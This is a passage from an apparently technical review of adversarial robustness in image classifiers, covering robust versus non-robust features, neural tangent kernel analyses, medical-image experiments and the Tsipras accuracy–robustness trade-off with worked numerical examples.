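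Adversarial training can make this conflict appear in practice. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied linear regression with "core" features that determine the outcome and "spurious" ones that are only correlated with them. For weights $w$, the worst attack turns the squared error into

$$\big(|y-w^\top x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2,$$

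so training favours weights with a small dual norm. Moving half the weight from a core feature to a nearly identical spurious one reduces the dual norm from 1 to 0.71 for $\ell_2$ attacks and to 0.5 for $\ell_1$ attacks. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks it stays at 1, and the spurious feature helps only if its scale is larger. If it is three times as large, a third of the weight gives the same output, and the attack can shift that output only a third as far.

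They then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks on Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy more for all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones than for standard networks. In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to their class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same tint. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that these spurious features may differ from the imperceptible ones blamed for adversarial examples, but their results still contradict the general claim that spurious correlations cause vulnerability.

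Adversarial perturbations can also reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) fitted a linear classifier to synthetic Gaussian data, perturbed the data to fool it, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. When the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier rely on it less. When the correlation was very strong, this happened only if the core feature separated the classes well.

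A causal classifier can be provably safe against a more limited adversary than the one in the definition of robust usefulness, which attacks both classes. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) considers people who change their own features to obtain a favourable decision, while those who already have one change nothing. Under several assumptions, some classifier that ignores spurious features makes no errors after these changes.

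"Causal" can also mean causing the network's prediction instead of the label. In *CausAdv*, a method for detecting adversarial examples, Debbi (2024) calls a filter in the last convolutional layer causal if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class. A fragile pattern that a network relies on is causal in this sense.

### Finding content and style in data

Even if vulnerability did come from style, labeled images alone would not be enough to identify which parts of an image are style. The X-ray data also fit a story in which the marker causes the label. In that story, each patient is first assigned a marker, the label matches it 90% of the time, and the fracture feature then depends on the label. Both stories give the same joint distribution of marker, fracture feature and label, so no number of X-rays from this hospital could distinguish them. One could distinguish them by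 moving patients to the other scanner and checking whether their bones are still broken.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues built their graph from human knowledge because learning one from high-dimensional data is difficult. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a different graph, in which the label, the perturbation and all remaining factors are direct causes of the image.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that it is too simple to treat the object as causal and the background as non-causal, as recent work often does. When they removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell considerably for many classes but hardly changed or even rose for others. Their training method therefore estimates for each image whether the background helps or misleads, and corrects only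 for the misleading part.

This method takes the object's outline from a heat map of the regions that another, already robust network relies on. The division into causal and non-causal regions is therefore an input to the method and partly reflects what adversarial training had already selected. This division also can't determine which features are robust, because an adversary is allowed to change the object's pixels as much as the background's.

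## Estimating usefulness and robustness of features in trained networks

Goh's formula gives the exact robust usefulness of a linear feature. The neurons of a trained network respond nonlinearly to an image, so researchers have to estimate their robust usefulness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) says the key question is which features are both useful and non-robust, because in the models it analyses the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from non-robust features.

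### Scoring one neuron

Suppose a network separates two equally common classes, and one neuron in its last hidden layer has the output $h(x)$. Applying the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues to this neuron takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the neuron's output over unmodified images, and set $f(x) = (h(x)-m)/s$.
2. Average $y\cdot f(x)$ over the images to estimate the usefulness $\rho$. If the result is negative, replace $f$ with $-f$.
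3. For each image, search for the allowed change $\delta$ that makes $y\cdot f(x+\delta)$ as low as possible, keeping $m$ and $s$ from step 1. PGD can do this if it follows the gradient of this neuron's output instead of the gradient of the classification loss.
4. Average the lowest values found to estimate the robust usefulness $\gamma$.

The sign flip in step 2 makes even a useless neuron look slightly useful. Two CIFAR-10 classes have 2,000 test images between them, so a neuron unrelated to the label will typically get an estimate of about 0.02, and the highest estimate among 512 such neurons will be about 0.07. Choosing the sign on separate images removes this bias.

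### Why a gradient attack gives only an upper bound

The attack in step 3 finds an allowed change for each image, but the worst allowed change may lower the product of label and feature further. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore either correct or too high. A negative estimate shows that a neuron is non-robust, but a positive estimate may only mean that the attack was weak.

A common type of neuron illustrates this problem. It computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose $z$ is 1 for every image of class $+1$ and −0.5 for every image of class $-1$, and the adversary can move $z$ by up to 0.8. The outputs are 1 and 0, which become $+1$ and $-1$ after normalisation, so the usefulness is 1.

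For class $+1$, PGD lowers $z$ to 0.2, and the product of label and feature falls to −0.6. For class $-1$, the output is flat around $z=-0.5$, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged, with a product of 1. The estimated $\gamma$ is the average, 0.2, which makes the neuron look robust. But the adversary could have raised $z$ to 0.3 for class $-1$, which would have reduced the product to 0.4, so the true $\gamma$ is −0.1. Attacking $z$ instead of the output avoids this particular failure.

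One-step attacks are even less reliable. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) measured how far an attack distorts the features in each layer. It used PGD because the one-step sign attack often misses adversarial examples, especially on networks trained against that attack.

Showing that a feature is robust requires a proof that no allowed change does more damage. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives exact guarantees of this kind for linear classifiers whose inputs are sparse linear features, each using only a few pixels. Sparsity helps because it lowers the dual norm of the weights. For nonlinear networks that take these features as input, the paper can only bound the network's sensitivity.

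### From single neurons to the classifier

The mixtures $x_1+10x_3$ and $x_1-10x_3$ showed that non-robust features can add up to a robust classifier, because an adversary has to choose one change for all of them. In general, if a classifier gives every feature $f_j$ a weight $w_j \ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\sum_j w_j f_j(x+\delta)\Big] \;\ge\; \sum_j w_j\,\gamma(f_j).$$

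The right-hand side allows a different change for each neuron, so it can be much lower than the left.

Robust features can also produce a fragile classifier when some weights are negative. For example, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the large, noisy coordinate $x_1$ has a robust usefulness of 0.57. Adding the faint, clean coordinate $x_2$ gives the feature $x_1+x_2$, with a robust usefulness of 0.47. A classifier that subtracts $x_1$ from $x_1+x_2$ uses only $x_2$, and its accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3% under attack. Scores for single neurons therefore don't determine whether the network is robust.

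Other studies attack the whole classifier and record how its neurons respond. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) did this with PGD and reported that adversarial training makes neurons less sensitive. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) examined how sensitive a network's output is to changes in single features of the last hidden layer. It found similar distributions of this sensitivity for a standard and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible if adversarial training makes neurons respond less to input perturbations but leaves the output about as sensitive to individual neurons.

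*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) scored individual neurons in the second layer and found them clearly more robust in an adversarially trained network than in a network with standard training. The gap was larger in higher layers.

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) tries to separate robustness from usefulness completely by measuring robustness as how close a network is to linear around each input. It finds that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers usefulness. But a linear classifier gets a perfect score on this measure even when a small attack can reverse its prediction, as with a classifier that sums 400 weak coordinates.

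Switching neurons off tests their effect on the classifier's behaviour more directly. *Suppress and Diversify* scored each neuron of a ResNet-18 by how much its output changed under natural corruptions, relative to the change in the image. The share of neurons below a fixed threshold fell with depth. The researchers then kept either the most stable or the least stable half of the neurons in the first stage, set the rest to zero, and retrained a linear output layer on clean images. The network with the stable half lost less accuracy under corruption. Because the corruptions are given, computing the scores requires no search for a worst case, but the scores therefore provide little evidence about robustness to an adversary.

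### The neural tangent kernel

A neuron is only one part of a network, and its effect depends on the layer that reads it. Tsilivis and Kempe wanted features that add up to the network's whole prediction, and obtained them from the neural tangent kernel. This kernel comes from a linear approximation of the network $g(x;w)$ around its starting weights $w_0$:

$$g(x;w) \approx g(x;w_0) + \nabla_w g(x;w_0)^\top (w-w_0).$$

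The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the image. The kernel compares two images by the gradients of the network's output for them:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w g(x;w_0)^\top\,\nabla_w g(x';w_0).$$

A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error for image $x'$ with label $y'$ changes the output for another image $x$ by about $\eta\,\big(y'-g(x';w)\big)\,\Theta(x,x')$. When the kernel value $\Theta(x,x')$ is large, learning from $x'$ therefore strongly affects the prediction for $x$.

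In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the weights move, and the kernel changes with them. Cagnetta and colleagues explain why this stops in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With suitable random starting weights, the network can fit the data while its weights stay extremely close to where they began, so the linear approximation becomes exact and the kernel stays fixed. Training then has a solution in closed form. If $X$ is the set of training images, $Y$ the list of their labels, and the initial output is zero, the fully trained network predicts

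$$g_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

The matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ holds the kernel value for every pair of training images. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular patterns across the training set, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Writing the inverse in terms of them splits the prediction into a sum of features:

$$g_\infty(x) = \sum_i g^{(i)}(x), \qquad g^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\,v_i^\top Y.$$

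The factor $v_i^\top Y$ measures how well the labels match pattern $i$, and $\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i$ extends the pattern to a new image. Suppose there are only two training images, $x_a$ with label $+1$ and $x_b$ with label $-1$. Each has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with the other. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 gives both images the same value, and the one with eigenvalue 1 gives them opposite values. The labels match only the second pattern, so the first feature is zero everywhere and the second is $\Theta(x,x_a)-\Theta(x,x_b)$. The network therefore gives a new image the label of the training image it resembles more.

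Eigenvalues also determine what the network learns first. After training time $t$, the network has fitted a share $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of the labels' component along $v_i$. When it has fitted 95% of a component with eigenvalue 3, it has fitted only 63% of one with eigenvalue 1.

### What the kernel features look like

Tsilivis and Kempe first checked that the kernel and real networks have the same weaknesses. They trained wide two-layer networks at a small learning rate on MNIST and on cars and planes from CIFAR-10. Attacks computed from the kernel, without access to the trained weights, lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and eventually reduced it to zero.

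They then scored the features of several fully connected and convolutional kernels. They used 10,000 training images of cars and planes, which give 10,000 features. A feature's usefulness was its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness was its accuracy after a one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack on that feature alone.

The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and were similar across architectures. To see what a feature responds to, Tsilivis and Kempe plotted its gradient with respect to the image. For a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth the horizontal edges. Many other features among the first 100 were useful but non-robust, and their gradients looked like noise. Goh's plot of single linear directions had shown no features that stood out in this way.

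Since training fits features with large eigenvalues first, these networks learn most of their robust features early and add the fragile ones later. That would explain why accuracy can keep rising during standard training while robustness falls. The robustness scores are upper bounds, because the features are nonlinear and the attack takes only one step. For the full kernel classifier, a ten-step attack did almost no more damage than a one-step attack, but the same may not hold for each feature.

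To test whether keeping only the robust features works as a defence, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and built classifiers from the highest-ranked ones. On cars and planes, these classifiers had some robustness, and there was an optimal number of features to keep. On ten-class MNIST, no selection gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. They concluded that the robust features of a standard model are probably not enough for robust classification.

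Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, reported a more hopeful result for neurons. They selected neurons in the second-to-last layer whose outputs stayed consistent as the input changed, and found that some subset could bridge the gap between clean and robust accuracy. This result and Tsilivis and Kempe's negative one can both be right, because the two studies select from different lists of features and the negative result applies only to combinations that keep the features' original weights.

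### How adversarial training changes the kernel

The kernel of a network of ordinary width changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked this in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once with adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. They measured the kernel's rotation as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, treated as vectors. This ignores changes in overall size, which they measured separately.

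The kernel rotated further under adversarial training than under standard training, but mostly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). After that it almost stopped rotating and growing, whereas under standard training it kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger. The 20 largest eigenvalues also accounted for a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues under adversarial training.

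Tsilivis and Kempe interpret the larger share as a shift towards robust features, some of them new. This interpretation assumes that large eigenvalues are still associated with robustness after adversarial training, but they computed their feature scores from fixed kernels and unmodified training data. The shift also depends on the type of attack. When they trained on MNIST with a one-step attack, the share of the largest eigenvalues fell below its level in standard training.

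### Entangled features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tested whether many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, although the noise-like gradients suggest that these features are unrelated to what people see. If they do, a network that learned only non-robust features should still recognise images in which only robust features predict the label.

The researchers trained two such networks with the relabelling method, one with random target classes and one with fixed targets. The fixed targets guard against leakage from robust patterns. They made the test images the same way as the "robust" training set described earlier, by altering a random image until an adversarially trained source network responded to it as it did to a real test image. They repeated this with source networks trained against $\ell_2$ changes of different sizes $\varepsilon$, where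 $\varepsilon=0$ means standard training.

| Dataset and relabelling | Original test set | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=1/16$ | $\varepsilon=1/4$ | $\varepsilon=1/2$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.8% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
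| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 25.4% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9, a set of larger photographs in nine classes. The $\varepsilon=0$ column doesn't test the hypothesis, because a standard network's features are mostly fragile. In the other columns, the fixed-target network beat chance by only one to four percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-9 it scored about twice the chance rate, which is much better evidence.

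Both results depend on the altered images containing no useful non-robust features, which matching a robust network's outputs does not guarantee. When Crawford and colleagues made training images by this method in an earlier experiment, non-robust features re-emerged. Some of the accuracy in the table may therefore come from non-robust features that the method reintroduced and that are unrelated to visible parts of the object.

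The study also found that networks share slightly robust features more than fragile ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly when they came from another standard network, but 79.9% when they came from one trained at $\varepsilon=1/16$. Adversarial examples aimed at a chosen wrong class rarely fooled other networks when made with a standard network, but did so far more often when made with a slightly robust one. Shared vulnerability is thus not limited to the most fragile features, which complicates using transfer between networks as evidence for those features.

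### Biomedical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applied the relabelling method to five medical datasets of 32 × 32 pixel images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). The researchers used random target classes and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and perturbed only the training images that the original network classified correctly.

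The networks trained on the relabelled images did well above chance on the ordinary test images of all five datasets, though leakage is again possible. To estimate what robust features can do by themselves, the researchers used TRADES with the same budget. They tested every network on clean images and on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. These are the balanced accuracies for two of the datasets:

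| Dataset and training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On corrupted OctMNIST scans, the standard network was barely better than chance, which is 25% for four classes. Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on most datasets, but not on PneumoniaMNIST. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks had balanced accuracies of 57% to 74%, while the others fell to almost zero. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern on clean images.

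The researchers conclude that non-robust features help when new images resemble the training data and hurt when they don't. They recommend avoiding these features where shifts in the data are likely and safety and interpretability matter most, and keeping them where the goal is accuracy on familiar data. However, they had no images from independent sources and did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

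The first half of the conclusion, which rests on clean images, is better supported than the second, which rests on corrupted images. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes in general, which could help against noise or blur even if the network had not been relying on useful fragile patterns. The networks trained only on perturbed images provide some separate evidence for the second half, since most of them fell to just above chance on corrupted images. But the PneumoniaMNIST network still did well, so a pattern that an adversary can easily reverse may survive ordinary corruption.

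### How far the estimates depend on the list of features

The share of a network's features that are non-robust depends on what counts as a feature. Neurons and kernel features give different lists, and the list of kernel features grows with every training image. The relabelling experiments do not identify individual features, so they can show that perturbations contain something useful, but not how many features are involved. Lau and colleagues define each neuron before the output layer as a feature, but their experiments measure only whole classifiers.

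Sparse autoencoders could supply another list of features. They re-express a layer's output as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that autoencoders reconstruct the layers of more robust networks better, but reconstruction error is measured over a whole layer and doesn't score individual features. Researchers have also begun to test the features themselves under attack, as in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* names autoencoder tests on real networks as the next step for the theory that adversarial training discards non-robust features.

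It is easier to show that a network has at least one useful, non-robust feature. A single neuron with a clearly positive $\rho$ and a clearly negative estimate of $\gamma$ is enough, because a stronger attack could only lower the estimate. The neuron might still be a mixture of a robust signal and a fragile, useless direction, which these two scores cannot detect. Relabelling with fixed targets can help tell the cases apart if the perturbations come from an attack on that neuron and the new network can weight the parts of the mixture separately.

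## One strong feature against many weak ones

Researchers can only estimate which features are robust in a trained network, but with artificial data they can choose the features in advance and prove how an accurate classifier must use them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) does this for a distribution whose features are single coordinates, one strong and the rest weak. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same distribution to compare $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks.

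### A worked example

As before, the two labels are equally common, and the strong coordinate $x_0$ equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The weak coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_d$ each have mean $\eta y$ and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The strong coordinate $x_0$ then gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak coordinate is right only 51.2% of the time, because its class means of ±0.03 are small compared with its noise. The average of all the weak coordinates has the same class means, but its noise has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The class means are therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

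An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak coordinate. This shifts the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the sign of the average matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The adversary can shrink the strong coordinate only from 1 to 0.94 in size, so its sign still matches the label 95% of the time.

A classifier can also combine the strong coordinate with the average of the weak ones. The most accurate rule follows the strong coordinate when the average is within 0.005 of zero, and follows the average otherwise. A more cautious rule raises that threshold to 0.02.

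| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.03 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of weak coordinates | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate rule | 99.95% | 67% | 0.6% |
| Cautious rule | 99.2% | 93% | 15.1% |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into the ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that a classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one. Under the larger attack, the strong coordinate has an ordinary error of 5% and no boundary error, while the most accurate rule has an ordinary error of 0.05% and a boundary error of 99.4%.

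### The theorem

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other classifier can avoid this conflict. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes of size $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof needs only the $\ell_\infty$ attack from Tramèr and Boneh's proof, which gives the weak coordinates the distribution of the opposite class. An attacked input from class +1 whose strong coordinate is right has the same distribution as an ordinary input from class −1 whose strong coordinate is wrong. A classifier that gets the attacked input right therefore gets the ordinary one wrong. Likewise, an attacked input whose strong coordinate is wrong has the same distribution as an ordinary input from the other class whose strong coordinate is right.

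Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong coordinate is wrong, and $v$ its error rate on those whose strong coordinate is right. Then

$$\text{standard error} = (1-p)u + pv, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = pu + (1-p)v.$$

Multiplying the standard error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pu + \frac{p^2}{1-p}v$. This is at least the accuracy under attack, because $p \ge 1/2$ makes $p^2/(1-p)$ at least $1-p$. So if the standard error is at most $\delta$, the accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$.

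With $p = 0.95$, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%, as in the paper. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the strong coordinate attains it. The bound is almost exact at higher accuracies too, since the cautious rule has a standard classification error of 0.79%, which gives a bound of 15.1%, the same as its robust accuracy in the table.

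The proof doesn't involve a training set, so more data cannot remove the conflict. The conflict does depend heavily on the budget, though. At a budget of 0.03, half what the theorem requires, the cautious rule comes within one point of the best possible standard accuracy and two points of the best possible robust accuracy.

### What standard training chooses

The theorem limits accurate classifiers but leaves open which classifier training will find. Tsipras and colleagues answered this for a linear classifier, the soft-margin support vector machine. It minimises

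$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the best weight vector $w$ has length 1. The first term is the hinge loss, which penalises an input unless label times score reaches 1. They proved that if $p \le 0.975$ and $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$, the resulting classifier has a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% at $\varepsilon = 2\eta$.

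By symmetry, the best solution gives all the weak coordinates the same weight. They then act as one coordinate, $z = (x_1+\dots+x_d)/\sqrt d$, which has mean $4y$ and standard deviation 1 when $\eta = 4/\sqrt d$. A classifier with all its weight on $z$ has an average hinge loss below 0.0004. If the weight on $z$ were less than $1/\sqrt2$, inputs with a wrong strong coordinate would alone add more than $0.016(1-p)$ to the average loss, which is at least 0.0004. So $z$ gets at least as much weight as $x_0$, and because $|z|$ is nearly always greater than 1, $z$ nearly always determines the prediction.

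For $d = 10{,}000$ the condition requires $\eta \ge 0.04$, so $\eta$ in the worked example is slightly too small and this step of the proof fails. The conclusion still holds. Minimising the hinge loss numerically gives $z$ about twice the weight of $x_0$, with about the same accuracies as the most accurate rule.

With adversarial training, by contrast, the best weight on a weak coordinate is zero once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\eta$, as with the faint coordinate in the earlier two-coordinate example. The classifier then uses only $x_0$ and keeps accuracy $p$ against any $\ell_\infty$ attack smaller than 1.

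Tsipras and colleagues found a similar division in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. In a deep network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. When half of each training batch was unmodified, robust accuracy was 37.6% and standard accuracy was 84.7%. The theorem could explain this trade-off, but so could a shortage of data or a poor choice of network.

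### Are real classes far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images lack the overlap between classes that the theorem relies on. They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels:

| Dataset | Within the training set | Between test and training sets | Usual $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
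| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

They also proved that if every two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so its own class is still the nearest. On CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change.

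The proof is sound, but it requires the whole distribution to be separated, and the measurements cover only samples. Samples from the Tsipras model would also appear separated, even though no classifier for its distribution is both accurate and robust. Two inputs from opposite classes differ mostly by noise in 10,000 coordinates, and their $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest of those differences. Among 50,000 inputs, the chance that any two with different labels are within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 4 is less than one in a billion. The classes would therefore appear separated by more than 60 times the perturbation budget of 0.06, compared with about seven times the budget for CIFAR-10.

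Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They also object that the theorem requires a budget of at least $2\eta$, while typical budgets are far below $r$. But $\eta$ is the class mean of one weak coordinate and $r$ is half the distance between the nearest images, so a budget far below $r$ can still be well above $2\eta$.

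Their results on overfitting are better evidence that much of the observed conflict is avoidable. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. The Tsipras model has no counterpart to this gap. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, and adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering standard accuracy. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy most when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it once there were enough. If scarcity were the whole explanation, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows.

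### When the learner is the obstacle

People recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny perturbations, which suggests that a robust and accurate classifier exists for ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues replied that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, started from the human example and looked for data on which accuracy and robustness conflict only for simple classifiers.

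In his first construction, every coordinate is weak: it equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise, and the adversary may change it by up to 0.5. With 10,000 coordinates, the sum has class means of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time, but the adversary can shift the sum by 5,000. He proved that every linear classifier on these data is vulnerable, however many coordinates there are. However, a classifier that rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack and remains 97.7% accurate.

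Each raw coordinate has a usefulness of 0.02 and a robust usefulness of −0.48, but the rounded coordinate has a robust usefulness of 0.02. Pooling weak evidence therefore doesn't make a conflict unavoidable by itself. The conflict in the Tsipras model also depends on Gaussian noise, which fills the space between the class means so that no rounding can separate a shift of 0.06 from ordinary variation.

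A robust classifier may also exist but be too hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reverses the proportions of the Tsipras model, with one faint coordinate and many strong ones. The strong coordinates are random values of ±1, and an arbitrary function of them determines the label. The faint coordinate is the label times a small number. A linear classifier that uses the faint coordinate is always right, and so is a robust classifier that computes the function. But because the function is arbitrary, a learner can discover it only one combination of strong coordinates at a time.

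For 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert's construction needs only 22 strong coordinates. These have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. As a result, no learning method can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over all possible functions. Natural images are surely more regular than an arbitrary function, but Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found directions that account for only a tiny part of the images' variation but allow high standard accuracy. The weak, useful features of the Tsipras model therefore have a counterpart in real images, whether or not the conflict they create is unavoidable.

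Network size and computing time can also limit robustness. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network may need to be exponentially large in the data's dimension to be robust on new inputs, even when the classes are well separated. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which a robust classifier could be identified from enough data, but a broad class of algorithms cannot find it efficiently.

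Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that if the classifier's complexity is unlimited, the robust decision boundary lies within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the most accurate one, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. This is consistent with the Tsipras theorem, because most of the data can lie within a small distance of the boundary. In the worked example, moving each weak coordinate by 0.06 changes the most accurate rule's prediction on more than 99% of inputs.

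### Whose label counts after the attack?

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues attributed the conflict to the usual assumption that an attack leaves the true label unchanged. They count a change to an input as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the original and changed inputs the same label. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, it has no adversarial errors by definition, so the conflict disappears.

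In the worked example, this would mean that subtracting $0.06y$ from the weak coordinates usually changes the true class. That is reasonable if the weak coordinates help define the class. But if the reference is a person who sees only the strong coordinate, the label stays the same and the attack succeeds. Such a person is right 95% of the time, so the reference is no longer the most accurate classifier. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off can return in this case. The theorem's arithmetic is correct either way, but its importance depends on who assigns the labels.

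Under the usual definition, they proved that the conflict disappears if the most accurate rule gives the same answer throughout the $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood of almost every input. They cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails this condition at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The distances between CIFAR-10 images would allow a slightly larger budget, 0.106, so the study is another reason not to treat those distances as a safe radius. It was still unclear whether the condition holds at the usual, smaller budgets.

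### When standard training misses a robust solution

Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, standard training may not find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-coordinate distribution that many classifiers fit with perfect accuracy, but they say training with any standard loss leads to a non-robust one. On this distribution, adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is predictive, and achieves perfect standard and robust accuracy.

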